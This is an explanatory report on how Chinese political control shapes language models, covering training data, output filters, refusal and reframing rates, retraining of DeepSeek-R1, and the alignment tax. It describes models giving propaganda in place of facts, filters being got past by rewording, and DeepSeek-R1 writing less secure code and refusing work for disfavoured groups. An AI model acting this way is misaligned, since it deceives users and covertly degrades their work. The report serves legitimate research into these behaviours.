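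Political content also appears in some tests of general knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes CMMLU, a Chinese-language benchmark that covers subjects such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. The benchmark also has a "security study" section, with questions about China's military and American strategy. A model's politics could therefore slightly raise or lower its score on a test meant to measure capability.

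The CAC continues to check services after they launch. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its own report, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Companies that break the Interim Measures face penalties under several other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which has carried higher fines since amendments took effect in January 2026.

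Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A factory's inspection system, a bank's internal coding assistant and an unreleased research model can all be exempt. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because a developer that trains one model for every purpose still has to ensure that the model, or at least its public version, can pass inspection.

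### State media in the training data

The 2024 technical document also restricts pretraining data. Companies are not supposed to collect text from a source if more than 5 percent of the source's content is illegal or harmful. A government can also influence pretraining without giving developers orders, because it controls much of what people publish.

Waight and colleagues (2026) investigated this influence in six studies published in *Nature*. They looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that includes 189.5 million documents in Chinese. According to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 1.64 percent of these documents, or about 3.1 million, closely resembled text that the state had scripted or curated. The share was far higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, so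 a model learns about these subjects disproportionately from the state.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained a model on 64,000 state-scripted examples. Fortune (2026) reports that the original model said China was an autocracy, while the retrained model described it as democratic and used the party's term "people's democracy".

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The team also compared 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, since such countries differ in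 many other ways, but the retraining experiment makes it more plausible that state media is part of the cause.

Translating a question between Chinese and English can change its meaning, so differences between a model's answers may not be political. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing answers to questions in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts. When asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority in its Simplified answer and described camps, surveillance and genocide in its Traditional one.

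Every popular model that Ahmed and colleagues tested showed some bias of this kind. The bias probably comes from state-published text in the training data. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use, contained text from 325 of the 326 government and state-media sites the researchers looked for. Traditional Chinese isn't a neutral baseline, though, since writers in Taiwan have their own political views. A model may also adjust its answer because Simplified characters suggest that the reader is in mainland China.

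The effect can be extreme even in models that no Chinese regulator controls. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about camps in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. It denied the camps' existence in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of 10 answers in French and English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral had no obvious reason to teach its model to deny the camps, so the denials probably came from the training data, although the test can't identify which data.

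State media thus gives the Chinese government some influence over foreign models at no extra cost. Any capability that models lose by training on state media is also hard to detect, because American developers train on some of the same text, and a comparison between Chinese and American models would miss any loss they share.

### Political lessons in post-training

Pretraining makes some answers more likely than others, but a regulator wants specific behaviour, which developers can teach in post-training.

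Building political control into a language model takes little effort. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) trained a small American model, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to sensitive questions about China. Some answers came from DeepSeek's official R1 service and were often evasive, and the rest came from Claude. The more DeepSeek answers the training set contained, the further the model's answers moved from those of other models. The change was measurable after one pass through the training set.

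Developers may also pass on political behaviour by accident. The German company Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. Jarvis AI reports that about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records used in the model's later training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Aleph Alpha attributes those answers to these records, but they make up only about one in 2,700, and nobody has tested the explanation by retraining the model without them.

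Post-training is not reliable enough to satisfy a strict censor. A model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a question one day and answer it the next. It can also make up a forbidden claim in reply to a harmless question. Users can often get around a refusal by rephrasing their request, as Liu and colleagues confirmed for Chinese models.

### Why companies add filters

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone can't meet China's legal requirements. The volume of training data makes it practically impossible to remove everything objectionable. A company that falls short risks losing its service. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered at least two websites to stop offering generative AI because they had not met the requirements. A filter can catch what training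 misses, and a company can update it within hours of a new scandal without retraining the model.

Ablove and colleagues studied the filters of five services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and translated them to produce versions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each service every version five times and recorded the data passing between the service and their computer to distinguish blocks by a filter from refusals by the model. The table shows the share of questions that a filter blocked at least once.

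| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The same regulator oversees all five services, so the differences must come largely from the companies' own choices. A service with a low figure may still restrict what its model says about politics. Doubao's model, for example, may have refused to answer or given the official line, leaving its filter nothing to block, but the study did not measure this.

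Filters can act at several points. An input filter checks the question before the model sees it. Four of the services used one to block "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a code Chinese internet users invented for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Each filter blocked the same questions in all five attempts.

Output filters, which scan the answer while the model is producing it, were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers they blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked every time. This is to be expected, because the model words its answer differently each time and may not use a word that triggers the filter.

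Output filters also block harmless answers. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the filter then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek's filter often blocked the same question.

The filters also let some censored text through. To avoid making users wait, a service sends an answer to the user's computer in pieces, before the output filter has checked all of it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the text sent before an answer was hidden was on average almost as long as a complete answer. The researchers also got past every input and output filter they tested by changing the wording.

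Some services search the web before they answer, which gives censors more material to control. DeepSeek completed a search for only 15 percent of the questions that passed its input filter. It answered 22 percent of those, compared with 88 percent when it skipped the search. Searches may have lowered the answer rate by bringing in forbidden material, since the services' most common sources included sites that China blocks, such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. But DeepSeek may also have searched mainly when the question itself was sensitive.

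### When another company runs the model

A downloaded open-weight model comes without the developer's filters, so the only censorship left is what the developer trained into the weights.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared DeepSeek's own R1 service with a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon. They asked both, along with six other models and services, 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and measured how much each one's answers differed from the rest. DeepSeek's version stood out clearly, but Amazon's did not. The two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable on 100 sensitive questions about American politics, so a general weakness on political questions does not explain the difference.

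Similarly, Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, while the open-weight version of its model, Llama 4, did not. Companies outside China also control what their services tell the public, although they choose the limits themselves.

Moving a model to a different host doesn't always remove its political controls. Mendès France tested GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on Mistral's European servers. GLM refused or gave propaganda in 64 percent of its answers in Chinese and 47 percent in English. The R1 test was less likely to detect this kind of control because it only looked for answers that differed from those of other models. DeepSeek has also used training for political control before. In early 2024, Yu found that its model followed the party line both on DeepSeek's official website and on Hugging Face.

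### How often Chinese models refuse

In one of the most careful comparisons of Chinese and foreign models, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, most of them from 2023. They based the questions on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and generally asked each one in 100 separate conversations. They connected directly to the models instead of using the public websites, so their results may miss some of the filtering that ordinary users encounter.

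When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, a correct answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention her arrest. The share of completely inaccurate answers ranged from about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM to 22 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they scored. The two groups overlap, and DeepSeek, the most advanced of the four Chinese models, was the least accurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. This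 might be deliberate evasion, or the model might have made it up because its training data contained very little about Liu.

Political rules are not the only possible reason for these gaps. Chinese developers use different data, serve different customers and may have fewer resources. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways:

- They asked the questions in English as well. All the models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if censored Chinese text were responsible. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
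- They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people can freely look up on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If Chinese models were just worse or more cautious, they should have refused these about as often as the others. They refused them much less, and the gap with American models shrank.

The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four models released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it also came from an academic group, which may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation was the cause.

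Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the political element by asking models for help with the same political activities in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about the invented place. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but not for the same petition in a Chinese city.

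The task was the same each time, so general caution can't explain a difference this large. However, sensitivity about China is not unique to models whose developers answer to Beijing. American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none about the foreign country, perhaps because they had learned that political activity is dangerous in China.

Chinese models helped with, or at least did not outright refuse, about one in seven of the requests about China. They also refused an average of 42 percent of requests for criticism that didn't involve organising anyone, across all three settings. A ruler who wanted to hear complaints while preventing protests therefore couldn't rely on this control for either.

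### From refusal to the official line

Counting refusals is becoming a poor way to measure obedience. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can describe pictures. They looked for state-aligned framing, their term for answers that promote the government's account of a subject, such as describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade".

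Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers with such framing rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33 percent, while refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 percent. The later models also wrote much longer answers. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but a user who gets a fluent description of a parade has no such warning. Researchers who search for phrases like "I'm sorry", as Pan and Xu did to count refusals, would also miss it. Yang and colleagues found that such a search caught 73 percent of refusals but less than 5 percent of the reframed answers.

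The trend can't show what the whole industry is doing, because it comes from one company's small models and the last generation had a different design from the others. Yang and colleagues also used other AI models to label the answers, and these missed more than half of the framing that three human experts found in a sample. The true rates could therefore be considerably higher.

China's tests give companies a reason to make this change, because a model can fail by refusing too many political questions. Newer models also write better, so they may be better able to give acceptable answers to questions that older models would have had to refuse.

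In tests in October 2026, Ozerov found the same pattern in recent text models, with DeepSeek as the main exception. DeepSeek also stood out in Aleph Alpha's September results. Its V4 Pro model refused about two thirds of the sensitive questions, according to Jarvis AI. None of the six Chinese models gave balanced answers more than 41 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. Aleph Alpha sells its own AI to governments as an alternative to foreign systems, so it benefits if Chinese models look bad. But it published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

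The Chinese models' answers to questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced, with some exceptions. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer began with a fairly balanced account but ended by defending China's way of governing the internet. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found a stronger effect. When asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models recited China's official positions instead, and sometimes stopped mentioning the other country at all.

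### Differences between models, languages and settings

Tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make the control look weaker. For each question, CAISI measures what share of the party's talking points a model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had been the most censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests. Kimi scored close to zero in Spanish and Arabic, even lower than in English.

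These figures are compatible with Aleph Alpha's because the tests measure obedience differently. An unbalanced answer that repeats only one of several talking points would count fully against the model in Aleph Alpha's test but only partly in CAISI's. CAISI has also changed its questions, so its scores for Kimi can't be compared with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek.

Language affects almost every result. Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 16 percent of answers in Chinese and 6 percent in English, and all nine models they tested had more of it in Chinese. Ozerov found that the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. This suits the Chinese government fairly well, because it most needs to control its own citizens.

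The form of control also depends on the language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded 23 percent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this for only 2 percent of requests in English. A test in English that counted only refusals would miss much of the control that Chinese users experience.

Political bias varies a great deal between models from different companies, even when the companies face the same rules. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found far less bias in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B than in MiniMax's M2.7 and suggested that Chinese developers may have some freedom to choose their level of censorship. The state's rules are broad enough to allow this.

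A model's behaviour also depends on the situation it appears to be in. Ozerov found that Chinese models were generally less favourable to Beijing when told they were working for a company in the United States. Forcing a model to answer "yes" or "no" sometimes changed the results substantially, and led models to reason about which answer the tester expected. Some developers outside China have retrained Qwen models to reduce their political bias, but the original views still sometimes appear.

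Chinese models also became less obedient when Ozerov ran them as coding agents, which use software tools to work through a task in several steps. On the same political questions, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often than they did as chatbots. This may be because developers did most of their political training on ordinary conversations, and it carries over poorly to other work. If so, a regime that wants obedient agents will have to extend that training to the tasks for which companies most need capable models.

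## Does political control lower a model's general ability?

In 2023 and early 2024, when China's chatbot rules were new, some observers expected censorship to severely weaken the country's chatbots. Yu explained at the time that varied training text makes a model more capable but also more likely to write something the government forbids. A developer might therefore have to choose between a good model and a legal one.

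Yu's own tests only partly supported this view. The best Chinese models came close to ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. All four could criticise China's semiconductor policy, and they raised every point that ChatGPT did. They did worse on questions closer to politics. When Yu asked for an imaginary speech about China for Donald Trump's first day in office in 2025, DeepSeek's website and both versions of Baichuan refused.

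A politically censored model can still be highly capable. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be highly censored in Chinese, scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test of knowledge, against 89.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to NIST. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

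A better test is to compare two versions of the same model, and two American companies made this possible by retraining DeepSeek's R1.

### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer

In 2025, Perplexity and Microsoft each took the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 and retrained the model to answer questions it had avoided. The resulting models are Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity, an AI search company, trained R1 to stop censoring its answers. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to find 40,000 prompts about them. It then prepared a factual answer to each prompt, with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained R1 on the results. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85 percent of the sensitive questions, and the new one censored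 none.

Perplexity's version scored almost the same as the original on four tests of language and mathematics. The largest change was on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems, where the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent, or about a third of a problem. Perplexity concluded that the retraining "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

Microsoft used much more data, with about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where R1 reportedly showed bias, and 110,000 safety examples to make the model better at declining dangerous requests. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft then tested the result on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 had blocked. It also ran its tests on Perplexity's version, so all three models can be compared under the same conditions. The scores below are percentages.

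| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to blocked subjects that were uncensored | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| MMLU, humanities only | 79.4 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences only | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |
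| Writing code | 70.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Completing unfinished code | 26.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 |

Microsoft wrote in its model card summary that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples". It evidently meant "unblocked", because its table gives 99.3 percent as the uncensored share.

The two uncensored versions of R1 moved in different directions on Microsoft's 11 measures of general knowledge. MAI-DS-R1 changed by between −0.5 and +1.8 points, and R1 1776 by between −1.3 and +0.2. Changes this small could come from chance or from the details of the retraining. If censorship had been holding back R1's general ability, both versions should have improved.

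Removing censorship can't fully explain MAI-DS-R1's big jump in completing code, because R1 1776 was just as uncensored and got worse at the same task. Microsoft limited the length of answers in its coding test, so MAI-DS-R1 may have scored higher because it had learned to reason more briefly.

The other large change was on simple mathematical word problems in Chinese, where R1 1776 lost 8.4 points while its score on the English versions barely moved. The standard set has 250 problems, so this is about 21 more wrong answers, probably too many to be chance. The same retraining did not lower its score on the much harder AIME problems, so it seems to have damaged the model's ability to work in Chinese more than its mathematical ability. MAI-DS-R1 gained two points on the same Chinese problems, so this damage is avoidable.

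The clearest harm to an unrelated skill in these experiments came from removing political control. A few tens of thousands of examples about politics can make a model worse at arithmetic in one language, and a developer who tests only in English would miss it. Training that adds political control probably carries the same risk.

### Why removing control doesn't measure the cost of adding it

The capability cost is the gap between R1 and an R1 that DeepSeek never controlled. Perplexity and Microsoft measured something else:

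measured change = losses that retraining repairs + side effects of retraining

Suppose political control had lowered R1's score by 3 points, and retraining then recovered 1 point but also did 1 point of new damage. Retraining would leave the score unchanged, and an observer might wrongly conclude that political control had not lowered it.

Retraining also can't make up for useful text that DeepSeek may have left out of pretraining. DeepSeek's engineers could have tried several ways of training R1 on politics and discarded those that made it worse at mathematics. The published model would then show no loss, but the failed attempts would have used time and computing.

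Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 to refuse fewer political questions, but it also added safety examples, which cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 44.1 to 20.9 percent. The model's scores therefore combine the effects of both changes. The result is still informative, because general ability stayed about the same.

These experiments rule out one version of the pessimistic view, that political caution impairs all of a model's reasoning and removing it would make the model better at everything. They can't rule out permanent damage from earlier stages of training. Average scores also hide failures that appear only in specific circumstances, like the less secure code that Hirundo reported for certain clients.

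### A separate control inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether its political behaviour is separate from everything else it does. A model represents each word or piece of a word it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that particular concepts often correspond to particular patterns in those numbers, which they call features.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that one model has and another lacks. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 100 million matched pieces of text, using an additional network called a crosscoder. A crosscoder learns a single list of features from which it can reconstruct the internal activity of both models as they process the same text. Part of the list was reserved for features that could describe only one of the models.

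Researchers found a feature in Qwen, but not in Llama, for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, it answered with propaganda, and when they weakened it, it answered more truthfully. Across 30 test prompts, the text stayed coherent at every strength that changed the model's politics. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama, which had its own feature for American exceptionalism.

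They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt. These were less reliable, appearing in only some runs of the analysis, while the broad feature appeared in every run. In a second comparison, they found a similar broad feature in a small DeepSeek model. That model is built on Qwen3, so this is weaker confirmation than a match in an unrelated model would be.

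Qwen's political behaviour seems at least partly separate from its other abilities, much as the Soviet wheat breeder Luk'ianenko kept the official line at least partly separate from his other work. One adjustment changes Qwen's politics and leaves it able to write sensibly. If political behaviour depends on a few separable features, a developer can probably train it without disturbing much else. The scores of the retrained R1 models are consistent with this.

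This does not prove that political training did not reduce the model's general ability, though. Whatever created the feature may have changed other parts of the model. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured coherence, and a model can get worse at mathematics and still write coherent paragraphs. They also make no claim about where the feature came from. Alibaba may have trained it deliberately, or Qwen may have learned it from state media.

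A separate control can also affect unrelated answers if it is too strong. When the researchers strengthened Qwen's feature and asked about other countries, the model began writing about the Chinese Communist Party. When they strengthened a feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. So the damage may depend less on whether a model has a political control than on how strong its developer makes it.

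### The alignment tax

Developers outside China also train models to refuse some requests, and researchers have measured how this affects the models' general ability. They call the resulting loss of ability the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is about safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of this tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The remedies they tried reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it.

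In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger loss in models that reason step by step before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. The answers in the SafeChain set include long reasoning, while those in the DirectRefusal set all have the same short thought followed by a refusal. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

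| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight chips, made the model very safe, but it lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. It had probably learned to stop thinking early, whatever the question. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models of the same size, although all three were built from the same Qwen model.

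How much ability a model loses depends heavily on the choice of training examples. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a test of graduate-level science by only about one point, compared with seven points for s1.1-32B. SafeChain's answers came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples resembling a model's own reasoning do less damage. But the first DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, so its score may have fallen less because it learned less from the examples.

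The same idea could explain why the two retrained versions of R1 differ in Chinese mathematics. Microsoft trained on answers that R1 had written. Perplexity imitated R1's style but didn't disclose where its answers came from, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out. But Microsoft also used about nine times as many political examples as Perplexity and added safety data, which could also explain the difference.

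Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training simply follows reasoning training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, avoided it by doing both at once. They define the tax as:

tax = score before safety training − score after it, or zero if the score did not fall

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. If the direction that improves safety partly opposes the one that improves reasoning, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues calculate both directions at every step and remove the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning.

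Suppose a model has only two weights, and its reasoning improves when the first goes up by 1. Its safety improves fastest when the first goes down by 1 and the second goes up by 2. The uncorrected safety step would therefore make reasoning worse. The corrected step leaves the first weight unchanged and still raises the second by 2, so the model becomes safer without reasoning less well. The correction is exact only for very small steps. It also weakens the safety training when the two directions conflict badly, so the method favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety.

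Sun and colleagues used this method to eliminate the loss of general ability in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the size of R1. The calculation does not depend on what the model is being taught, so a developer could replace harmful requests with questions about Tiananmen Square and preserve the model's mathematical ability in the same way.

These results suggest that how much political training lowers a model's general ability depends mainly on the developer's skill. A company that rushes to pass an inspection by training its model heavily on one-line refusals could seriously damage that ability, while one that mixes well-written political examples with plenty of mathematics and code may lose almost none of it. Models that refuse too much also fail China's tests, which discourages companies from training on one-line refusals, the most damaging kind of example.

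The analogy between safety training and political training is imperfect because safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests. Repeating the official line requires a model to make false or one-sided claims confidently, and the studies of the safety tax don't test the effect of training it to do that. But American models have also lost some ability through their own safety training, so only the additional loss from political training should be attributed to obedience.

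### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model ignorant. Moonshot did this with hacking when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published a comparison with a version that had not gone through this process. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As post-training increased, the model steadily got better at attacking software, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the text used between pretraining and post-training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

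Because anyone can download the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both training stages for the released version and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested this version and the one trained on everything, using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for the version trained on everything and 33.3 percent for the older K3.

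Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3 was still very capable at hacking. Much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had kept. K3 may also have learned about security in its original pretraining, which the removal didn't affect.

K3's own weakness at hacking may have had a similar cause. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was worse than American models at attacking software. If Fable refused to write attacks, K3 would have had none to learn from. This is conjecture, but K3.1 Pro's later improvement shows that general training can quickly close such a gap.

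These results are mixed news for a regime that wants obedience. The released K3.1 Pro is the version that nearly matched Opus 5.5 at coding, so removing a subject can't have ruined closely related skills. However, Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking, so we don't know whether the removal lowered the model's general coding score by a point or two. Removal also controls a model poorly when the model can rebuild what is missing from related material.

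### Could a developer filter history and law as cleanly?

A model can't deduce historical facts, such as how many people died in Beijing in June 1989, the way it can work out programming skills. Thorough filtering should therefore remove forbidden history more effectively than it removed hacking skills. The model might still answer questions about that history, since models often invent what they don't know. The Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist may have done this.

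Political subjects are also harder to separate from other material. Text about attacking the Linux kernel is fairly easy to recognise, but the famine of the Great Leap Forward comes up in memoirs, novels, farming statistics and studies of nutrition. China's technical rules make this worse by excluding any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. If 6 percent of an archive's pages are illegal or harmful, a developer who obeys the rule loses the other 94 percent as well.

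How much political control would harm a model's work in social science depends on the task. China had unusually few births during the famine of 1959–61, and the people born then are now reaching old age. A model that knew nothing of the famine could still use the birth figures to forecast pension costs correctly. But it couldn't explain why births fell, and it might treat the dip as an error and smooth it out. The model would mostly keep its skills in statistics, legal reasoning and economic theory, because it could learn them from other countries' examples. It would be least reliable on China itself, the subject on which Chinese officials and lawyers would most want to use it.

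Yu's tests from early 2024 contain small signs that political control may lower a model's general ability. When asked what drives relations between the United States and China, only one of the four Chinese models mentioned Taiwan. An analyst who relied on the other three would have got a fluent list that left out one of the most important items. These omissions may have come from missing data, political training or chance.

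The retrained versions of R1 provide little evidence about this kind of loss. Their scores on the humanities and social science parts of MMLU stayed within about one point of the original's, but those parts cover subjects such as philosophy, American law and world history, and few of the questions involve anything China censors.

There is also reason to doubt that Chinese developers now filter political material thoroughly from their training data. Yu got an answer in Chinese from Baichuan's website that described China as a socialist country under the rule of law. The site's English answer explained the difference between rule of law and rule by law, and put China in the second group. Microsoft uncensored R1 using answers that R1 itself had written, which also suggests that the model already contained much of the forbidden material. These companies seem to have kept most of the political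 text and trained their models' behaviour afterwards. If so, the small losses in today's models reflect that less damaging method, and a government that insisted on removing the knowledge itself could expect a larger loss of general ability.

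## Does political control cause failures in unrelated tasks?

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote worse code when prompts contained names such as Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't include such names, so a model could have this flaw and still score well on them.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

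CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek's R1 on 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. The researchers gave R1 each task under 121 wordings of a one-line instruction. The plain wording said only that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. R1 did each task five times under each wording, for a total of 30,250 requests. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so none of DeepSeek's external filters could interfere.

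Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human graded 85 of the same answers, and compared with those grades, the model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

With the plain wording, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet", the figure rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent, which the company describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. The effects were often larger in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

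When the researchers asked R1 for a web application for Uyghurs, it wrote one with a working sign-up form but an administrator's panel that anybody could open without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

R1 also refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1's visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-sentence apology. This is the most convincing part of the study. The gap is far too large to be chance, recognising a refusal doesn't require an AI judge, and the behaviour must come from the weights because there was no filter.

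### How strong is the evidence about insecure code?

The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is less certain. Each of the 120 other wordings produced 250 answers. If the plain wording did too, a simple statistical test gives about a 3 percent probability of a gap this large arising by chance. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but across 120 comparisons, three or four wordings would differ this much from the plain one by chance, about half of them upwards. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

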